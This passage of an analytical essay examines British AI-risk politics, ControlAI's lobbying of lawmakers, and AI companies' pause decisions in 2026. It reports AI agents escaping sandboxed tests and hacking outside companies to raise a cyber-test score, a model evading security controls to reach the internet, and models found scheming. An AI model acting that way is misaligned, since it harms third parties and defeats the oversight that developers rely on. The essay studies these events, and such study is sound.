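Velikhov could talk to Gorbachev because he already belonged to the Soviet scientific elite. People who think AI could cause human extinction have approached British politicians both as insiders and as strangers. In 2023 the heads of the leading AI companies discussed the danger with the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in Downing Street. Since December 2024 ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against developing superintelligence, has written to politicians it did not know to ask for meetings.

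### Sunak and the Bletchley summit

In March 2023 Sunak's government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law for the time being. On 24 May he met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The government's account of the meeting listed existential threats among the risks they discussed. Six days later all three men signed a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had drafted it. Sunak said the government was looking at this very carefully, and in June he announced an international summit.

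In October Sunak said in a speech that humanity might, in the most extreme and unlikely cases, lose control of AI altogether. He announced an AI Safety Institute to test the most capable models, but said that people should not lose sleep over the danger and that Britain would not rush to regulate. On 1 and 2 November he hosted the summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

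The order of events suggests that the company heads and scientists helped persuade Sunak that the danger was real. But they can't account for everything he did, because in April, a month before the meeting, he had already announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which later became the institute. ChatGPT had also been in the news for months, and he wanted Britain to lead the world on AI regulation. He presumably already thought human extinction would be bad, so he most likely changed his mind about how probable it was. His response was also fairly easy for him to make, since neither the summit nor the testing institute imposed legal duties on the companies.

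### What Labour kept

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Keir Starmer's government kept the institute, and in February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He told it to focus on threats such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and not to work on bias or free speech. It continued to study loss of control. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the Labour peer Lord Hunt quotes the institute's December 2025 report on the possibility of a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems".

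The institute has survived two changes of prime minister, unlike Obama's pandemic office, which closed under his successor. But the institute has no statutory powers. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, the peer Lionel Tarassenko has proposed amendments that would give it some.

Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that Starmer's government never produced its promised AI bill, and that there has been no progress on one under Andy Burnham, who replaced him in July 2026.

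### How ControlAI briefs politicians

As a policy adviser at ControlAI, García Martínez briefed more than 70 politicians between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, and she describes the method in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

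She began with politicians who had shown an interest in AI, but this was slow, so she started writing to others without an introduction. More of them agreed to meet than she expected, often after several reminders. Two advisers usually gave the briefing, which lasted about 45 minutes. They then asked the politician to support a public statement and to suggest a colleague to approach. ControlAI hopes that supporters will go on to speak publicly and act in Parliament.

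García Martínez starts by showing the politician the 2023 statement and its list of signatories, and waits while they read the names. She does this because she thinks an adviser from a campaign group lacks the authority to say on their own that AI could kill everyone. Then she explains that developers train AI systems on data instead of writing their behaviour line by line, so even the developers do not really understand how the systems work. As evidence that a system might act against its developers' wishes, she uses tests by Apollo Research, which found that some models would scheme to achieve a goal. She also cites Kyle, who warned in 2025 that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic.

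The advisers bring newspaper articles and a poll that ControlAI commissioned from YouGov. In the poll, 79 per cent of people in Britain supported a UK AI regulator, and 87 per cent supported making developers prove that their systems are safe before release.

They also compare AI with other dangerous industries. Engineers have to show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load, and drug companies have to run trials before they can sell a medicine. The advisers argue that if AI is similarly dangerous, its developers should meet similar standards. A politician who disagrees has to say either that the rules for bridges and medicines are too strict or that AI is different. AI is different in at least one relevant way, because engineers know how to test a bridge but nobody has an agreed test that would prove a superintelligent system safe. Applying the same rule to AI might therefore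 amount to a ban. ControlAI would welcome that, but a politician who accepts the comparison may not realise that it could lead to a ban.

### Facts, authority and values

Most of this supplies facts or authority. The signatures make the danger more believable, and the poll shows politicians that voters would support them, which affects their incentives. The comparison with bridges relies on the principle that companies should show dangerous products are safe before selling them, which most politicians already accept.

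The objections García Martínez reports were also about facts. One staff member said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" A politician assumed that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. Others suspected that company heads were exaggerating to attract investors, or thought governments could not control AI because they had failed to remove harmful videos from the internet. In her account, nobody dismisses a small chance of extinction as unimportant.

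Some may have thought so. García Martínez warns that politicians are too polite to tell a visitor that the meeting was a waste of time. But ignorance is a plausible explanation for most of them. She estimates that 80 to 85 per cent were only somewhat familiar with AI. MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems.

In a summary of results posted under the name Andrea (2026), ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, argues that countries will not make the real sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence without "genuine understanding and conviction". He seems to expect conviction to follow once politicians understand the danger. This may be true of extinction, which hardly anyone favours, but a 45-minute meeting and a signature do not show whether a politician would accept lower economic growth or a dispute with the US government to prevent it.

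### What the signatories agreed to

The statement is milder than its reputation suggests. It begins by reporting that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, which a signatory can accept as fact without sharing their view. It then praises specialised AI for boosting growth and public services. Its strongest claim is that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. Finally, it says Britain can secure AI's benefits by delivering on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour MPs had stood for election on that promise, so they could sign without opposing their party's stated policy.

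Some politicians have since gone further. In February 2026 Hunt published his own case for a moratorium, which relies largely on warnings from company heads, MI5 and the institute, much as the briefings do. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). This was politically riskier than signing ControlAI's statement, because the government opposed the ban. If most of them had signed that statement first, those signatures reflected more than politeness.

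### How many the briefings persuaded

By mid-May 2025, about one in three of the politicians García Martínez had met supported the campaign. The most detailed later figures come from lgonza and a co-author's assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum. By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in devolved legislatures, whose members cannot vote on laws at Westminster. Of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI, about 48.5 per cent signed.

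About three advisers briefed British politicians over 16 months. This amounts to four person-years of work, or about 31 signatures per adviser per year. ControlAI had between 9 and 15 staff, and counting all of them gives between 6 and 10 signatures per person per year. That range is too low, since some staff worked on publicity or in other countries, but the publicity also helped the advisers.

A good number of politicians were willing to sign without hearing ControlAI's whole argument. ControlAI had held just over 160 meetings. If all of them were with politicians who did not yet support the campaign, a signing rate of 48.5 per cent gives about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so politicians must have signed by email, before a meeting began or in some other way. ControlAI's British subscribers also sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza estimates that these produced only 5 to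 10 supporters.

The conversion rate rose over time. If the two published rates are comparable, about six in ten of those briefed after May 2025 signed. The advisers may have improved their argument, or the growing list of names may have made signing feel safer. AI also got more news coverage during that year, which would have helped any campaign on the subject.

Self-selection makes the conversion rate hard to interpret. Miotti writes that the team approached all lawmakers, but only about one in ten of the roughly 1,700 members of Westminster and the devolved legislatures had met ControlAI by May 2026. Those who spent 45 minutes discussing AI were probably more worried about it, or more open to the subject, than those who ignored the emails. The rate does not show how many of the others would sign after a meeting.

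There is also no comparison group. Nobody could have signed ControlAI's statement if ControlAI had not written one, so the number of signatures cannot show what the briefings changed. It would be more useful to compare what politicians did afterwards, such as asking questions about AI or voting to regulate it. ControlAI could have tested this with little extra effort, because it could not brief everyone at once. It could have drawn lots to decide whom to invite first, then compared everyone in that group, including those who refused, with those still waiting. Hjort and colleagues likewise counted mayors who stayed away as part of the invited group. Camp and colleagues' null results are a good reason to want such a test.

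### Comparison with other campaigns

lgonza compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to judge whether 125 signatures was a lot, and concluded that ControlAI was the fastest or close to it. lgonza and a co-author both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. They declare this as a conflict of interest and let ControlAI comment on their draft. Many of their figures also came from ControlAI.

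The table uses their figures to calculate support per year of work by parliamentary staff. It leaves out Greenpeace's pledge for voters and a Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge that 1,152 local councillors signed in about two months, because neither campaign recruited legislators.

| Campaign | Politicians who gave support | Time | Parliamentary staff | Supporters per staff-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
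| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | About 3 | 31 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87, all MPs | 12 months | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 | 3 years | 0.5–2, informal | 8–33 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412, all MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | About 2–3 |
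| Results UK (global poverty) | 375 | 40 years | 6–8 | 1–2 |

ControlAI does well here, but Zero Hour may have done as well per employee working on Parliament. Zero Hour also had help from about 75,000 registered supporters. The last two rows are rough, because both organisations built long-term networks and their staff numbers presumably changed over time.

The comparison looks different if only MPs are counted, which matters because the Commons usually has the final say on British laws. ControlAI had signed up about 46 MPs, or some 35 a year. Zero Hour recruited MPs at the same rate, and the People's Pledge signed up 87 in a year. Friends of the Earth averaged 118 a year, although those MPs only had to add their names to a motion. Much of ControlAI's total therefore comes from peers, who don't face voters, and from members of the devolved legislatures.

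In ControlAI's favour, politicians were far less familiar with superintelligence than with climate change or the European Union. lgonza also set a high bar by choosing well-known and relatively successful campaigns for the comparison. But support for a cause is a poor guide to whether it will succeed. The Big Ask matters because Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008, three and a half years after the campaign began.

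### Access to ministers

ControlAI has mostly briefed backbenchers, who do not run government departments. By lgonza's count, ministers' published diaries for late 2024 to the end of 2025 list at least 530 AI-related meetings with industry or its allies and about one with ControlAI. At the science and technology department, which then led on AI, industry had almost nine times as many meetings as everyone else combined. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37, compared with 28 for everyone outside industry.

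As lgonza acknowledges, this compares ControlAI's weakest channel with industry's strongest. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, and MPs don't have to disclose whom they meet. Still, the government controls most of Parliament's time and usually wins votes, so even a fully convinced backbencher may have almost no influence on the law. ControlAI did brief the prime minister's office before May 2026, but Starmer was prime minister then.

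### Amendment NC12

The campaign's first attempt to change the law was an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted it with the organisation's help, and MPs tabled it on 18 March 2026 as new clause 12 (NC12). Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru backed it, including the Labour left-winger John McDonnell and the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne, who have both often defied their own parties.

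The proposal that the press called a "kill switch", printed in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would have allowed the government to give a minister the power to shut down data centres or the AI systems running in them. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system had helped cause this, and that it posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would then have had to explain the decision to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and practise for an emergency, and the government would have had to report every six months on possible causes, including "superintelligent AI".

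The Commons debated NC12 with many other amendments on 16 June. MPs voted on only three of the proposals and rejected all of them, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). NC12 was not among the three, so it fell without a vote when the bill went to the Lords. Had MPs voted on it, it would almost certainly have lost. In the closest comparison available, MPs rejected a register of hostile foreign powers by 258 votes to 151. Reversing that result would have required 54 of the MPs who voted against it to change sides, more than the total number who had signed ControlAI's statement by May.

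Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the Lords in early September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports that the government rejected the idea on 11 September, saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. This objection is about whether the power would work, so a minister could make it while caring about extinction as much as ControlAI does.

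In October the government tabled its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says is meant to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says that what is probably the same amendment would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If she is right, it may matter more than anything ControlAI's supporters proposed for the bill.

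ControlAI may have helped, since its supporters had raised AI emergencies in connection with this bill seven months earlier. But in July OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test, and in September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. These events gave ministers plenty of reason to act in October, even if they had never heard of NC12. Internal papers might show whether officials used NC12 as a starting point.

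### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 8 September Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security by evading or disabling the authorities. Regulators could not safely wait to see whether a finished system met this definition, so the bill would let the government monitor and restrict the resources needed to build one. It would also commit Britain to seeking an international ban.

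It is a private member's bill, meaning a backbencher introduced it without government support. Such bills seldom become law, and their sponsors often use them to draw attention to a subject. Parliament scheduled the next debate for 13 November, but Mondaq expected the bill to go little further.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in the autumn that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacks the power supply and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to train the most advanced language models there, so he saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes the lawyer John Buyers, who thinks Narayan overstated the law. A developer that trains a model on unlicensed work may have to pay the owners, but copyright law does not stop it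 from building a superintelligence with licensed material.

### Canada and the United States

ControlAI has copied its British method abroad. In Canada, one staff member met about 100 lawmakers in roughly nine months, and ControlAI says this led to a series of parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. Miotti and several other campaigners against superintelligence testified, which gave them a public platform. Neither the hearings nor the two House of Lords debates that the British campaign prompted changed the law.

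In the United States, the equivalent of about 1.2 full-time ControlAI staff briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period. ControlAI says it has also helped people send American politicians more than 195,000 messages in support of a ban. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that ControlAI has shared a draft bill with offices in both parties. As in Britain, ControlAI was trying to help write the law, and Camp and colleagues think lobbyists may have more influence at that stage.

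### Burnham changes his mind

On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point, where it might improve itself without human direction. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he wants countries to agree that people must stay in control of AI, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should benefit the public. The announcement does not include a frontier AI bill.

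AI seemed a peripheral subject for Burnham when he took office in July. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026) quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who thinks it took a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from the AI Security Institute to get Burnham "truly exercised". Burnham said the attack appeared to have used AI, though investigators had not established who was responsible. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026), the institute told him that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, but said it was "highly uncertain" about the pace.

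This fits Tomasik's prediction that governments would do more once smaller disasters began. The attack and the letter explain the timing much better than ControlAI's campaign does, since nearly two years of briefings had produced no comparable change in government policy. The campaign may still have contributed indirectly, because Burnham had faced months of questions and letters from politicians, some of whom ControlAI had briefed.

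Sunak's decision to found the institute in 2023 probably mattered more. The institute could test the most advanced models itself and report to Burnham from inside the government, so it had the authority that García Martínez felt she lacked. Two days before the committee hearing, Burnham had also asked Amodei and Hassabis, both of whom Sunak had met in May 2023, how worried they were about the pace of progress.

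## The heads of AI companies and their stated concern about risk

Amodei and Hassabis already believed that AI might be dangerous when Burnham consulted them. Both signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, as did Altman. All three run AI companies, which gives them more influence over the danger than almost any minister has. Because the warnings reached them long ago, their conduct tests the later steps of the chain: whether worried people use their influence, how long their commitments last, and whether their decisions lower the risk.

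### How the warnings reached them

Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg, who had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines and thought they might be very dangerous. Two years later Hassabis warned Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, that even a colony on Mars would not be safe from a hostile AI. Musk then invested in DeepMind, partly to monitor it. Musk and Altman both recommended *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far cleverer than people might pursue its goals at their expense. Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog in early 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

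Musk's quarrel with Google co-founder Larry Page was partly about values. Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that in 2015 Page predicted an AI utopia and called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life (Fortune, 2026). He said this insult was why OpenAI existed. This is his own account of his motives, given 11 years later in a case he had brought. If it is right, he failed to change Page's values and helped to found a competitor to Google instead.

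The emails from 2015 show more interest in beating Google. On 25 May, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI", run so that the technology would belong to the world. By 2016 Musk was worried that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", Tom's Hardware reports. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Musk also insisted that OpenAI raise billions of dollars to stay relevant beside Google, according to Metz and Ghaffary (2024).

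Amodei trained as a biologist and began working on AI in 2014 because he hoped it would speed up the search for cures. In 2016 he and several colleagues, including Christiano, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because nobody told it not to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls wondering whether to work on AI at all. He decided that the size of the risk depended on the choices of the people who built it. He later led research at OpenAI, then left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021.

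### Cautious builders or a faster race

On the favourable reading, somebody was going to build powerful AI anyway, and early warnings put people who took the danger seriously in charge of some of the leading companies. Amodei calls his strategy a "Race to the Top". He asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies almost always take more interest in it afterwards. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied the development of stronger models to stronger safeguards. OpenAI published a similar framework that December and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, although the British government had also pressed companies for such policies before the Bletchley summit.

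On the unfavourable reading, the warnings created competitors. Altman said in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warns that superintelligence would kill everyone, had done more than anyone to speed up the development of AGI. His reasons were that Yudkowsky had interested many of its builders in the subject and helped DeepMind raise money. Amodei concedes that his strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objects that Anthropic's example encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even the best current safety is "woefully inadequate".

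Both readings can be right, but the evidence for the acceleration is better. Google already had chatbots when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and then hurried to release one to the public. The benefit of better safety practices is harder to confirm because nobody can observe the accidents they prevented. Anyone who warns a powerful person about AI also has to persuade him that it will be enormously capable, and an ambitious listener may conclude that he should build it first.

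### Why a head who cares may not slow down alone

Suppose companies A and B are equally close to a powerful new system, and each can either race or take extra time for safety work. The head of A counts a catastrophe as a loss of $500 billion or $1,000 billion, depending on how much she cares about it. She multiplies that loss by its probability and subtracts the result from her profit. The head of B faces the same choice and weighs it the same way. The figures are invented.

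| Choice | Chance of catastrophe | A's profit | A's result if a catastrophe counts as 500 | A's result if it counts as 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 10% | 50 | 0 | −50 |
| Only A slows | 9% | 20 | −25 | −70 |
| Only B slows | 9% | 80 | 35 | −10 |
| Both slow | 5% | 45 | 20 | −5 |

At $500 billion, A does better by racing, whatever B does. B's head reasons the same way, so both race and get 0, although they would get 20 by slowing together. This is a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the companies' position. Exchanging promises would not solve it, because each side would gain $15 billion by breaking its word. A law with a fine of more than $15 billion would remove that gain.

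If A counts a catastrophe as a loss of $1,000 billion, she still races if B races, but if B slows down, she would rather slow down too. She no longer needs the threat of a fine to keep her promise, but she does need a way to check that B is keeping his. She would slow down alone only if she counted a catastrophe as a loss of more than $3,000 billion, because slowing alone would cost her $30 billion and reduce the risk by one percentage point. Making a company head care more about catastrophe can therefore make an agreement easier to keep without changing what she does on her own. In reality there are more than two companies, and a third that ignores the agreement makes slowing down less worthwhile for the rest.

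Consistent with this reasoning, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A month earlier, Amodei had warned that AI companies were themselves a major source of risk, because they control the data centres and the best models and can influence millions of users (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)).

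The original pledge lasted less than two and a half years. Competition is the best-supported cause of the change, because the new condition refers to it directly. Amodei may have remained just as worried but concluded that pausing alone would achieve little. His concern may have made him less willing to pause, since he was also terrified of authoritarian governments gaining control of powerful AI.

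### Incidents and pauses in the summer of 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into Hugging Face and at least one other company, Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios describes Altman as a leading proponent of faster AI development, but he said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. In August OpenAI announced that it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Harrison Dupré reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (2026) that the company was slowing both development and release because of concerns about security and alignment (whether models act as their developers intend).

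The incident explains the timing of this pause much better than a change in Altman's values, because he had called AI a threat to humanity's survival 11 years earlier. Legal risk may have contributed, since OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' computers, but the company would have had reason to fix its security even if nobody could sue. The pause was also short, and on 3 September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

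At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, in which its Claude models had left supposedly sealed test environments and got into the systems of outside organisations. It stopped some outside cybersecurity tests and paused training for several weeks in the environments it considered riskier. These measures followed its own incidents as well as OpenAI's, so they are weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders would have paused out of conviction alone.

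On 28 July employees of the leading companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They did not ask their employers to slow down immediately. The letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch and 1,324 by the time Willison described it. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so the letter had support from some senior leaders as well as other staff.

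OpenAI endorsed the letter, but wrote that the world would need to slow progress "at some point in the future" (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). Altman dropped that qualification within seven weeks. Meanwhile, other company heads supported Hassabis's proposal for an industry body to test the most advanced models. But in mid-August the companies still had no formal agreement to slow down (Siegler, 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*).

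### The September essay and the replies

By 9 September OpenAI was calling for mandatory national regulation. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) treated this as a plea for outside help. Two days later Bloomberg reported that Altman had told staff he might coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) connected this to resignations, warnings from former researchers and disclosures about the agents. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Pausing training costs a company less if it can use the same chips to serve paying customers.

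In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that a more capable group could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little from the weak models of the time, but he now thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

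These are changes in belief about how soon the danger would arrive and how useful more time would be. The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026) notes that Amodei's essay also followed public resignations by researchers with links to Anthropic, which may have affected when he published it. The Hugging Face attack is better documented as a cause, because he cites it himself and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had published an investigation of it 17 days before the essay.

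Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first, which would let rivals check each other's promises but would not itself slow AI development. Amodei warned that parts of the second were "legally challenging" without government support. Competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, so a company head who coordinates with rivals may be breaking the law.

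Altman replied the same day that he agreed and that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access" (Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026)). He added that his company had been discussing the subject for weeks, which the report of his staff meeting supports. His quick promise to match Anthropic is a good example of the Race to the Top. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he expected the shift towards safety to have drawbacks, but thought them worth accepting to maintain confidence in American AI companies. Maintaining that confidence gave him an incentive to support the shift, in addition to his conviction.

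Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he did not outline a policy. His record gives little reason to expect him to stop developing AI while others continue. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, two weeks after registering his own AI company, xAI.

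On 15 September Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, disagreed with the call for a general slowdown. He implied that it was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. If companies can be trusted to delay dangerous models individually, they have less need of an agreement. Judging by the table, relying on individual companies might fail because a company that delays bears all the losses from the delay, while everyone benefits from the lower risk. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the July letter.

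### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September an OpenAI model in training got round its security controls and reached the internet. By 25 September the company had paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with outside tools. It also reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

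An incident triggered this pause too, but OpenAI responded more broadly than in August, even though the breach seems to have done less harm. Altman's public promise eight days earlier may explain the difference, as may the resignations and staff pressure. But OpenAI had also just disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites, which increased its legal and political exposure. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating the industry, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions. The inquiry became public only on 30 September but had reportedly been under way for weeks, so OpenAI may have known about it at the time of the pause.

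OpenAI later said it had paused at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)), so competition doesn't explain the pause, though it helps to explain why the pause ended. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November, and Google had released a new model called Gemini Neon. Shelving GPT-6.1 therefore delayed OpenAI's next release by only weeks. The delay may still have been useful if the newer model was safer.

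### What became of the promises

Anthropic carried out much of its September commitment. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-level access (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). Six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools, and METR may publish its findings without approval, apart from limited redactions (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). Anthropic also chose Accenture, a consulting firm that it pays directly and that was already its business partner. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that people in this role should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

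OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He notes that OpenAI connected the agreements to the White House accord the companies signed in September, without mentioning Altman's pledge. He suspects the company was retreating from the stronger commitment, but hopes the first phase will lead to more.

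A company's promise to admit evaluators does not show whether it has slowed down. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Much of the period METR studied came before Amodei's essay, so this does not prove he broke his word. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also said Anthropic had removed a great deal from the published report, partly so that others could not copy its methods. These cuts make METR's work harder to check.

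### Anthropic delays a training run

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to improve the model's security and alignment, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers to safety, security and related work and was moving more than 100 other employees.

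Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and products kept appearing on schedule, including two new models on 9 November. The company had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" on 26 October, listing it as a risk to investors in the prospectus for its share sale. Its shares, which had been trading for 11 days, rose about 7 per cent on the morning of 30 November. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the essay may not have caused the rise.

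The prospectus also makes the delay more credible because, as Tech Trenches acknowledges, a false statement there could bring legal trouble. The delay is the best evidence among the companies' 2026 decisions that conviction mattered, because Anthropic reported no new incident and no rival had promised a similar delay. But Anthropic wanted the time partly to protect its model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and even a company that cared only about profit would protect those from theft. The summer's attacks were also recent enough to have influenced the decision.

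Amodei considers a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay looks smaller compared with METR's estimate. If Anthropic stopped all development for six weeks and worked at double speed for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still make as much progress as in 92 weeks at the old pace. Smaller experiments in fact continued during the six weeks.

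On the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. They complained that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. The head of company A has the same problem if she would slow down but can't see whether company B is slowing down too. OpenAI published a measure of how its models had improved over time and suggested that companies could use it to set shared limits.

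Altman wrote that this was not a natural position for him, because he loved technological acceleration, "but I love people more". No other company head came as close to describing a choice between values. He did not say that anyone had changed which of the two he loved more, and the reason he gave was a belief that systems vastly beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control.

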